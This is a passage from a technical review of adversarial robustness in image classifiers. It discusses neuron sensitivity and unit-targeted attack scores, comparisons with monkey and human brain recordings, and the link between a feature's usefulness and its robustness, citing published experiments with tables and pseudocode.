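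`margin` runs the rest of the network and subtracts the rival class's logit from the true class's. The harm shows whether the change in these channels is enough to lower the margin, which is what Coppola and Lee test. The repair shows whether the error depends on that change. The two are equal at the penultimate layer but can differ earlier in the network. For example, if either of two channels can activate the same later unit, swapping in one adversarial channel may flip the label, but repairing only one leaves the error in place.

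A mixture of natural and adversarial channels may be a state that no real image produces, and later layers could respond to it unusually. Repeating the swap with activations from an image with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation would show how much of the harm comes from the mixing. In a residual network, a swap inside a block leaves the skip connection unchanged, so even swapping every channel there doesn't reproduce the full attack.

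Testing each of 512 channels takes 512 partial passes per image, and testing every pair takes 130,816. A faster approximation multiplies the change at each position by the gradient of the margin there and adds up the products for each channel. It is reliable only for small changes, since the gradient doesn't account for ReLUs that the attack switches on or off.

None of the networks in these two substitution studies were adversarially trained, so it is unknown whether a few first-layer channels can also cause the error in an adversarially trained network, or whether more of these channels contribute to it.

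### Penalising σ during training

Zhang and colleagues also tested sensitive channels by training a network to keep them stable. Their method, Sensitive Neurons Stabilizing, adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda \sum_l \sum_{m \in \Omega_l} \frac{1}{\dim F_l^m(x)} \left\| F_l^m(x) - F_l^m(x') \right\|_1 ,$$

where $\Omega_l$ is the set of penalised channels in layer $l$. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 they used λ = 5 and layers 8 to 13. They penalised the top 10% by σ, all channels, or a random 10%:

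| Penalised channels | Natural images | ℓ∞ PGD | Carlini–Wagner | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% | 42.6% |
| Sensitive, chosen once | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% | 44.5% |
| Sensitive, chosen again every epoch | 85.8% | 39.4% | 14.6% | 44.0% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% | 43.4% |
| Random | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% | 43.3% |

NAttack doesn't use gradients, so the gain under it is some evidence that the penalty doesn't merely hide the gradients from PGD. On ImageNet, penalising the sensitive channels of a ResNet-18 raised accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%, but there were no runs that penalised all channels or randomly chosen ones.

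On CIFAR-10, the accuracies under PGD fall in the order one would expect if the sensitive channels mattered most, but the differences are small. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.5 points. Only the random version was trained three times, with a spread of 0.3 points, so it's unclear how much of the 1.7-point gap between sensitive and all channels would remain after retraining with new seeds.

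The three penalties also differ in strength at the same λ. If the top tenth of the channels accounts for 30% of the total σ, the penalty on all channels starts out more than three times as large as the penalty on the sensitive ones, and the penalty on a random tenth is only a third as large. The best λ is probably different for each set, and tuning it separately would show whether the choice of channels matters or just the size of the penalty.

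Another missing control is the same fine-tuning without a penalty. The penalised networks began as a standard network, and only layers 8 to 13 were then fine-tuned, whereas the figure of 37.4% comes from ordinary adversarial training. The missing control might give a different accuracy, and without it one can't tell whether penalising random channels does harm, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, or whether the fine-tuning procedure itself lowers accuracy by a few points.

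Choosing the sensitive channels again after every epoch worked no better than using a fixed list from the standard network, even though the penalty reduced the σ of the listed channels during training. Perhaps the ranking hardly changes, or perhaps the benefit comes from stabilising channels with large activations, whether or not they are currently the most sensitive.

Fine-tuning lowered σ in layers 8 to 13, but σ stayed high in the first seven layers, which were frozen with the standard network's weights. Yet the finished network was slightly more accurate under PGD than the one with ordinary adversarial training. High sensitivity in the lower half of this VGG-16 therefore didn't prevent the upper half from learning to withstand the attack about as well as ordinary adversarial training does.

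## Scores from attacks aimed at one unit

All the scores so far use images built to fool the whole classifier. The alternative is to run a separate attack on each unit, with that unit's own activation as the objective. Write $F_k(x)$ for the activation of unit $k$ (the pooled value, if the unit is a penultimate-layer channel) and $s_k$ for its standard deviation over natural images. The unit-targeted score is

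$$T_k(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{s_k} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left| F_k(x_i + \delta) - F_k(x_i) \right| .$$

A score of 2 means that on an average image, some perturbation within the budget moves the unit by two standard deviations. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) use this measure in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. (A different Guo and colleagues compiled the 23 robustness metrics.) Like σ/s, the score doesn't change when the unit's activation is rescaled or a constant is added to it.

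### A linear unit

Take a unit that computes $w \cdot x$. A perturbation δ changes its output by $w \cdot \delta$. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' example, the change under an ℓ∞ budget is largest when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} | w \cdot \delta | = \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

De Alfaro (2018) notes in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* that the same maximum holds for a ReLU unit whose output is positive and increasing.

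Suppose $w = (3, -2, 1, -2)$ and the classifier's margin is the sum of the four inputs. The best attack on the class lowers every input by ε, which changes the unit by $-\varepsilon(3 - 2 + 1 - 2) = 0$, so the unit has σ = 0. A perturbation of the same size aimed at the unit can change it by 8ε. A low σ under a class attack therefore doesn't limit how much an attacker could change the unit.

Exact cancellation is a special case, but near-cancellation is common when a unit has many inputs. If a unit has 3,072 weights of equal size, and their signs are unrelated to the signs of the class attack, an attack aimed at the unit moves it about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far as the class attack typically does.

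In a deep network, the link between the two attacks depends on the final weights. At the penultimate layer, the gradient of the margin $g$ between the true class $y$ and a rival $r$ is

$$\nabla_x g = \sum_k \left( w_k^y - w_k^r \right) \nabla_x F_k .$$

A channel with nearly equal weights for the two classes has almost no influence on the direction of the attack, so it moves only as a by-product of changes to other channels. Its σ may be low for that reason alone. If someone trains a new final layer for another task, attacks on the new classes could move channels that the old attacks barely moved.

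There is evidence of a similar effect between layers. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) trained linear classifiers on the activations of different layers of a ResNet-152 and attacked them one at a time on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Accuracy fell to 0 at the attacked layer, but the other layers affected were mostly nearby. Attacks on the final layers, which normal class attacks target, mainly affected late layers. An early layer can therefore look stable under the usual attack and still be easy to attack directly. However, this experiment measured the accuracy of each layer's classifier, not changes in the activations of single units.

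### Running the search

```
put the network in evaluation mode
for each unit k:
    s = standard deviation of F[k] over natural images
    total = 0
    for each of the N images x to be scored:
        best = 0
        for direction in (+1, -1):
            for each random start:
                x' = PGD that raises direction * F[k], within the budget
                best = max(best, |F[k](x') - F[k](x)|)
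        total += best
    T[k] = total / (N * s)
```

The search tries raising and lowering the activation separately. Guo, Lee and colleagues found that this makes the search less likely to get stuck, and that raising the activation usually gives the larger change. For a unit after a ReLU, this is because the activation can't fall below zero. They start each search with a budget of 2ε, then shrink it to ε. The step size starts at ε, and they cut it by 10% whenever progress stops. For each unit, they run 250 steps from each of 100 random starts and keep the best result.

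A failed search makes a unit look robust. This can easily happen when a channel outputs only zeros on the natural image, because the gradient of its output after the ReLU is then zero at every position and PGD has no direction to follow. The search can avoid this by using the values before the ReLU until the channel switches on.

Three checks catch many failed searches without new attacks. The largest possible change in a unit's activation can't shrink as the budget ε grows, so a score that is lower at a larger budget is wrong. The largest possible change also can't be smaller than the change a class attack causes within the same budget. Finally, one forward pass gives the activations of all units, so each image made for one unit can be tested on all the others. If an image made for unit 7 changes unit 12's activation more than the search aimed at unit 12 did, the larger value replaces the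 smaller one as unit 12's score.

The search gives a lower bound on the true maximum. For an upper bound, de Alfaro multiplies the absolute values of the weights through the layers:

$$\hat{s}^{(0)} = 1, \qquad \hat{s}^{(l)} = \left| W^{(l)} \right| \hat{s}^{(l-1)} .$$

No unit in layer $l$ can change by more than ε times its entry in $\hat{s}^{(l)}$. Ignoring the clipping of pixel values at black and white, the bound is exact for a single position in the first convolutional layer before the ReLU, so no search for a perturbation is needed there. It quickly loosens in deeper layers. If two units compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ and a third adds their outputs, the bound for the third is 4ε, but its output is $2x_1$ when both are active and can change by only 2ε. De Alfaro doesn't claim that the formula accurately describes a network's sensitivity, and penalising the bound during training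 did not make his ReLU networks more robust.

### Artificial units and neurons in the macaque brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues scored the units in the penultimate layer of three ImageNet networks. One was a standard ResNet-50, and the other two were a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-50-4 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this budget corresponds to a typical change of about 2/255 per value in a 224×224 colour image.

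In the standard network, the attacks changed units' activations by an average of more than 10 times their standard deviation on natural images. By comparison, replacing an image with an unrelated one would change a normally distributed activation by only about 1.1 standard deviations on average. An attack aimed at a unit can therefore push its activation far outside the range that natural images produce. Units in both adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive.

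The biological comparison used the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Electrodes recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT, and the signal at each site may come from several neurons. The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds, and a site's response was the number of spikes recorded there between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

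Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so the team attacked a model of it. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had a randomly weighted output layer with one output per site. They attacked this model, showed the resulting images to the monkey and, after the session, trained the model on the recorded responses. They repeated this cycle over six days. The measured shift at ε = 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days. On the last day, they used 42 images per site at each budget.

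The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the standard network's units, but slightly more sensitive than those of both adversarially trained networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues argue that better experiments could only strengthen this result, because attacks found with an imperfect model of the monkey's brain are weaker than attacks found with exact gradients. They also chose an estimator that tends to understate the neural response.

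The argument assumes that the search on the artificial units came close to the true maximum. Those scores are also lower bounds. A large error is unlikely with 100 starts and exact gradients, but the gap between the adversarially trained units and the IT sites was small, so even a modest error could matter. Search error is much less likely to explain the large difference between the standard and the adversarially trained networks. However, that comparison included only one standard network and two adversarially trained ones, and the attacks used the same norm as the adversarial training.

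The result also doesn't show that a monkey's vision is as easy to fool as a network. Guo, Lee and colleagues suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the population of IT neurons or a later brain area corrects the errors of single sites. IT sites already responded to perturbations at ε = 1, although human participants could tell those images from clean ones only 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At an average budget of 4.0, images from a site's least preferred category drove it as strongly as images from its most preferred one.

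Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, added the constraint that the perturbation should raise activity at one IT site without changing it at the others. In three examples from a group of seven sites, the target's activity rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations on average over 50 images, while the other sites typically changed little. These figures are not comparable with those of Guo, Lee and colleagues, because the search limited side effects on other sites rather than the size of the pixel change. They do show that a perturbation can affect one site selectively, so a unit that barely responds to one attack may respond strongly to another. The same constraint would work in an artificial network if the search penalised changes in the other units' activity.

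### Encoding models of the human brain

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, applied a similar score to encoding models, which predict the brain's response to an image by applying a linear layer to a trained network's activations. The response data came from functional MRI scans of four people, in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or scenes. The unit is a voxel, a small block of brain tissue, and the attack targets its predicted response. The scores therefore describe changes in the model's predictions, not the sensitivity of the network's own channels or any real change in a brain.

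Models built on 14 standard networks and models built on adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted responses to natural images about equally well. The models built on standard networks were highly sensitive to attack even at ε = 1 in ℓ2, the smallest budget tested, while those built on adversarially trained networks were considerably more stable. Shuffled noise of the same size had little effect on any model. The voxel scores under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice of norm made little difference. The search used only five steps at ε = 5, which is enough to show that the standard models are sensitive, but a longer search might find larger shifts in the robust ones.

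A predicted voxel response is a weighted sum of many activations, and an attack can shift that sum more, relative to its standard deviation, than it shifts any single activation. Suppose 100 channels each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated on natural images, and one attack raises every channel by 0.1. Each channel moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, but their sum moves by 10, which is a full standard deviation because the sum's standard deviation is √100 = 10. A layer can therefore be unstable even if all its channels have low unit-targeted scores.

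### Can an attack through one neuron flip the label?

A large $T_k$ doesn't show that the unit affects the label. Suri and Evans came closer to testing this by building attacks around single penultimate neurons. For each image they took the neuron with the smallest minimum push, worked out what the network would output if that neuron alone moved by this amount, and searched for an image that produces the same output. They also tried the top 16 neurons one by one and counted a success if any of them worked. These are the success rates under ℓ∞ budgets:

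| Network | One neuron | Any of 16 neurons | PGD on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10, standard | 34.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 15.7% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, standard | 98.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 31.9% | 48.6% | 62.3% |

Attacks aimed at one neuron succeed much less often in the adversarially trained networks, which agrees with their lower unit-targeted scores. But the search matches the network's output rather than the neuron's activation, so other neurons may have produced the required change. The table therefore doesn't show that changing one neuron's activation was enough to flip the label. Recording how much the chosen neuron's activation changed in each successful attack would settle this.

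### When the score is worth its cost

The unit-targeted score $T_k$ is the right choice for a worst-case claim, such as "no small perturbation can move this channel much". Such a claim matters if a later system will read the channel directly, because an attacker could then target the channel itself. The score also suits comparisons between systems that don't share a set of classes, such as a network and a brain. σ is better for studying what happens inside a network during an ordinary attack on the class, since $T_k$ includes movements that such an attack may never cause.

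The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every unit needs its own search on every image. A PGD-20 attack on the class takes 20,000 gradient steps for 1,000 images, and the resulting images can be used to score every unit in the network. For 512 channels and the same number of images, even a minimal unit-targeted search, with one start and 20 steps in each direction, takes 20.5 million steps, about a thousand times as many. With 100 starts of 250 steps in each direction, the total is 25.6 billion steps.

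Gradient-free searches are slower still. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used an evolutionary algorithm on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a full run for one unit took about 120 seconds. At that speed, 512 units and 1,000 images would take almost two years on their machine. More than 90% of their adversarial runs reached the limit of 500 iterations before meeting the stopping rule, although most had strongly suppressed the unit by then. Their figures can't be compared with those of Guo, Lee and colleagues, because the adversarial runs targeted only class scores and had no fixed budget. The runs on hidden units searched for images that *preserve* the activation.

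A first-order estimate takes much less computation, with one backward pass per unit and image. For small budgets, the largest change is about $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x F_k\|_1$ under an ℓ∞ limit and $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x F_k\|_2$ under an ℓ2 limit. McNeal and Ratan Murty warn that such estimates can be inaccurate at larger budgets, where the network no longer behaves linearly. One can use the estimate to screen all the units and then run the full search on a sample. A sample of 50 units and 100 images needs 5,000 searches instead of 512,000. The sample should include units with a low σ, because a class attack may have made them look stable when they are not.

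## Whether a low score marks a robust and useful feature

A channel whose activation barely changes, even under an attack aimed at it, is stable, but it may carry no information about the image's class. Calling it a robust feature also requires knowing how its activation relates to the label.

### Useful and robustly useful features

The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and in a deep network they take the penultimate-layer activations as the features. They use two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

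$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ y \cdot f(x) \right] \ge \rho .$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still does so under the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta) \right] \ge \gamma ,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Below, ρ and γ stand for the left-hand sides themselves. A useful non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero and a negative γ, so an attacker can turn it against the label.

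To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly towards a randomly chosen class, labelled it as that class and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked random to a person, but the network did well on ordinary test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

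With more than two classes, one can set $y = +1$ for one class and −1 for the rest, and weight the images so that the two groups count equally. Then ρ is the channel's mean on the class minus its mean on the rest, divided by twice its standard deviation. A perfect detector has ρ = 1, but without the weights, a perfect detector of one CIFAR-10 class would have ρ = 0.6.

### What a shift score leaves out

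The two definitions differ by a shift:

$$\gamma = \rho - \mathbb{E}\left[ \sup_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot \left( f(x) - f(x + \delta) \right) \right] .$$

The last term is the largest possible movement *against the label*, averaged over images. Neuron sensitivity differs because it ignores the label, uses a perturbation chosen to attack the class rather than the worst one for this feature, and takes an absolute value, which removes the direction of the movement.

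Four made-up features show what can go wrong:

| Feature | ρ on natural images | Shift under attack | Correlation with the label under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 against the label | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 against the label | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 towards the label | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moves twice as far as B but stays on the right side, while B ends up on the wrong side. B and C have opposite effects despite having the same shift score, and D is not useful even though it has the best possible score.

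The last column is only an upper limit on γ, since some other perturbation might hurt the feature more. The unit-targeted score $T$ from the previous section gives a lower limit, $\gamma \ge \rho - T$, so a channel with $T$ below ρ is robustly useful. A search can underestimate $T$, so a measured score below ρ is evidence, not proof. Because ρ cannot exceed 1, a channel with $T$ above 1 cannot be shown to be robustly useful this way. The penultimate units of the standard ResNet-50 that Guo, Lee and colleagues attacked had an average $T$ above 10.

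Scores for single channels are also hard to interpret because a channel often mixes several signals. Suppose a channel computes $0.6r + 0.8n$, where $r$ matches the label perfectly and no allowed perturbation can change it, while $n$ is unrelated to the label and an attacker can move it by 1. Then ρ is 0.6 and γ is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The channel counts as a useful non-robust feature, although its only useful part, $r$, is robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow such combinations, but argue from their experiments that these can't be the general explanation, because if they were, a network trained on the relabelled images would not have generalised. That argument concerns the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't rule out such a combination in any particular channel.

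### Channels that stay still because they do nothing

Feature D has a counterpart in real networks. Mądry and colleagues inspected two networks that they had adversarially trained on MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. In the first convolutional layer, both networks used only 3 of the 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image, and the bias and ReLU then turn it into a threshold, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$.

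Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5, and a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest black (0). The attack can raise a black pixel to 0.3, but the output there stays at 0. Lowering a white pixel to 0.7 reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.2. This drop of 0.3 on a fifth of the pixels gives the channel σ = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The other 29 channels have σ = 0 because their output doesn't depend on the image. A ranking by σ therefore lists the three working channels as sensitive and the 29 constant ones as perfectly robust.

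Counting only channels that always output zero can miss other constant channels. A filter whose weights are all zero outputs a constant, which is positive if its bias is positive, so the channel may be counted as active on every image when measured by activation frequency. Checking for zero standard deviation over natural images finds channels stuck at either zero or a positive value.

MNIST images are almost purely black and white, which makes thresholds unusually effective, so the same extreme sparsity is less likely on colour photographs. Even on MNIST, the thresholds weren't enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built these modifications into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

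Whole networks can also be stable but useless. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) measures a network's usefulness by its accuracy on natural images and its robustness by how close to linear it is around each image. Networks are highly robust but not very useful at the start of training, and adversarial training leaves them more robust but less useful than standard training does. Some of the lower shift in an adversarially trained network could therefore come from channels that carry less information about the class.

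### Plotting shift against usefulness

A plot with one point per channel separates these cases. At the penultimate layer, with $F$ and $F'$ for the pooled values on natural and adversarial images, the procedure is:

```
for each channel k:
    if F[k] is constant over the natural images:
        list k as idle and skip it
    for each class c:
        weight the images so that class c and the rest each count for half
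        s    = standard deviation of F[k]
        u[c] = (mean of F[k] on class c - mean of F[k] on the rest) / (2 * s)
        d[c] = mean of |F'[k] - F[k]| / s
    c = the class with the largest |u[c]|
    plot usefulness |u[c]| against shift d[c]
```

Taking the largest of ten values inflates the usefulness a little. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels gives the level to expect by chance, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 images per class. The corners of the plot read as follows:

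| | Low shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|
| **High usefulness** | Candidate for a robust feature | Useful, and possibly non-robust |
| **Low usefulness** | Idle, or unrelated to the classes | Reacts to the attack but says little about natural images |

A channel in the top left still needs to be tested with a unit-targeted attack before it can be called robust. For a channel in the top right, the direction matters, so one should also compute its correlation with the label on the adversarial images. If the correlation stays positive, the channel is more like A than B.

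Neither axis shows whether the classifier uses the channel. The classifier can give almost no weight to a useful channel, or a large weight to a useless one that affects the output only under attack. Scaling each point's size by the channel's largest weight adds this information. Low usefulness is weaker evidence in hidden layers, because pooling discards position and two channels may be informative only in combination. How often natural images activate a channel is also a separate quantity, so the work on Channel-wise Activation Suppressing needs separate support for describing rarely activated channels as non-robust.

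Comparing the plots of shift and usefulness for a standard and an adversarially trained network would show what a lower σ means. If the adversarially trained network's channels shift less but are equally useful, its features are more robust. If they shift less and are also less useful, the lower σ is partly due to the channels being less informative.

No published plot of this kind for both types of network was found, though one may exist. The closest comparison is in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020), but it covers only the robustness axis. It compares the robustness of every second-layer kernel in standard and adversarially trained networks, averaged over two networks of each type. Kernel robustness already differs clearly between the two types in this early layer, and the difference grows in higher layers.

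There is some evidence that classifiers can learn features that are neither robust nor useful. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained networks to tell drones from everything else and then applied the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. For two architectures, a new network trained on the relabelled images predicted the new labels of unseen ones almost perfectly. For the third, EfficientNetB0, it did no better than chance, and Lau and colleagues conclude that this classifier had learned features that were neither robust nor useful. But the perturbations had ε = 0.25 or more on the 0–1 scale, at least eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At ε = 4/255, the same architecture did better than chance. The experiment also tests whole networks, so it doesn't identify any individual channel as neither robust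 nor useful.

A feature's usefulness also depends on the task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features under other training methods, such as self-supervised learning, and found that they transferred poorly. A channel's position on the plot therefore holds only for the set of labels used to measure it.

### What sensitive channels respond to

If high-shift channels were mostly noise detectors, they would rarely match anything a person can name. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) tested this on a ResNet-152, using images in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. It enlarged each channel's map to image size and made a mask of the positions above the channel's top 5% threshold. It measured how well a channel detects a concept by dividing the overlap between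 the mask and the marked concept by the area that either covers. The channel's sensitivity is the average distance between its masks for the natural and the adversarial image. This measure is different from σ and doesn't change when the channel is rescaled.

A layer's 10 to 100 most sensitive channels matched concepts better than randomly drawn channels did (p < 0.05 in most cases), and the link was stronger in deep layers. Most of the top 100 were concept detectors. These results fit the top right corner of the plot better than the bottom right. They also agree with the suppression test by Zhang and colleagues, in which turning down sensitive channels ruined accuracy on natural images.

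Idle channels could produce part of this link. Their masks never change and match no concept well, so they lower the average for randomly drawn channels but never appear among the most sensitive ones. Drawing the random channels only from those that respond to the image would remove this effect. The threshold for counting a channel as a concept detector is also low, at an overlap of 0.04.

Sensitive channels might match concepts because they respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this idea, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in which only non-robust features predicted the label, then tested it on images in which only robust features did. Accuracy was 21% to 23%, compared with the 10% expected if the two kinds of feature were unrelated. In a stricter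 version, where the robust features pointed to a wrong class during training, accuracy was 11% to 14%. So the two kinds of feature overlap, but the overlap found in the stricter version is small.

A channel that matches a concept on natural images may not do so under attack. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, looked at the images that activated channels in the last convolutional block of VGG-16 most strongly. The natural images for one channel shared a visible theme, whereas the adversarial images had unrelated content. They also counted the channels that matched a marked concept:

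| Network | Objects, natural | Objects, attacked | Textures, natural | Textures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 30.9% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 33.8% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

In the standard networks, about four fifths of the object detectors stopped matching under attack. Adversarial training protected many of them in VGG-16 but almost none in ResNet-18, where it mainly helped texture detectors. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always make channels respond to the same things under attack. Dong and colleagues also added a penalty on the distance between natural and adversarial features, so these figures don't describe ordinary adversarial training.

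The segmentation images of Zhang and colleagues are more vivid but rest on less evidence. For one layer of each standard network, they show the three channels with the highest σ and the three with the lowest, using the five natural images that activate each channel most. The VGG-16 layer has 128 channels, so 122 are not shown. Choosing the strongest natural responses also makes a visible change more likely, because an attack that alters a channel's response at random will more often weaken an extreme value than strengthen it. If the picture for a low-σ channel doesn't change, the channel may be robust or just unimportant. Sampling channels and images at random, and using raters who don't know which image is adversarial, would make the evidence much stronger. Adding an adversarially trained network would connect the images to the comparison of σ.

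### Brittle features or blind spots

Even a large shift against the label doesn't show that a channel follows a brittle pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns, known as non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues measured how common these examples are and called them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

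The test trains four more networks with the same recipe and different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes a pattern that predicts the class, the other networks' outputs should change too. The test averages the four networks' class probabilities for the natural image and for the adversarial image, measures the distance between the two averages, and divides it by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes. If that typical distance is 0.8, an adversarial pair with a distance of 0.72 scores 0.9 and has changed a shared feature. A pair with a distance of 0.04 scores 0.05 and is close to a pure bug.

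These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under targeted 100-step PGD, where "bugs" are successful attacks with a score below 0.1:

| ε | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
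| 16/255 | 0.7% | not reported | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At ε = 8/255, the usual budget for comparing σ, almost every successful attack on the standard network changes shared features, while more than a third of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network are bugs. Comparing σ on successful attacks at this budget therefore compares different mixtures of the two kinds of attack. Adversarial training also made the features harder to change, with the average perturbation needed to alter them rising from 0.013 (about 3/255) in the standard network to 0.051 (about 13/255) in the adversarially trained one.

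A "dog" channel may rise by one standard deviation because the perturbation added a dog-like texture that other networks also detect, or because of a quirk in this network's weights. Both cases contribute the same amount to σ. The channel can be non-robust in both cases under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, since γ covers every allowed perturbation. But in the second case, the pattern the channel normally detects may still be robust.

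Computing σ separately for high-scoring and low-scoring image pairs would show which kind of attack moves a given channel. The pairs can be split more roughly without extra networks if training used random crops, rotations and similar changes. Crawford and colleagues applied such changes to adversarial images designed not to fool other networks, and 85.7% returned to their original label, compared with only 4.5% of ordinary PGD images.

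Both splits are approximate. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of example to lie on a continuous scale, and any cut-off such as 0.1 is a choice. Networks with the same architecture and training recipe may also share weaknesses that don't come from the data, and the score would then count some bugs as features.
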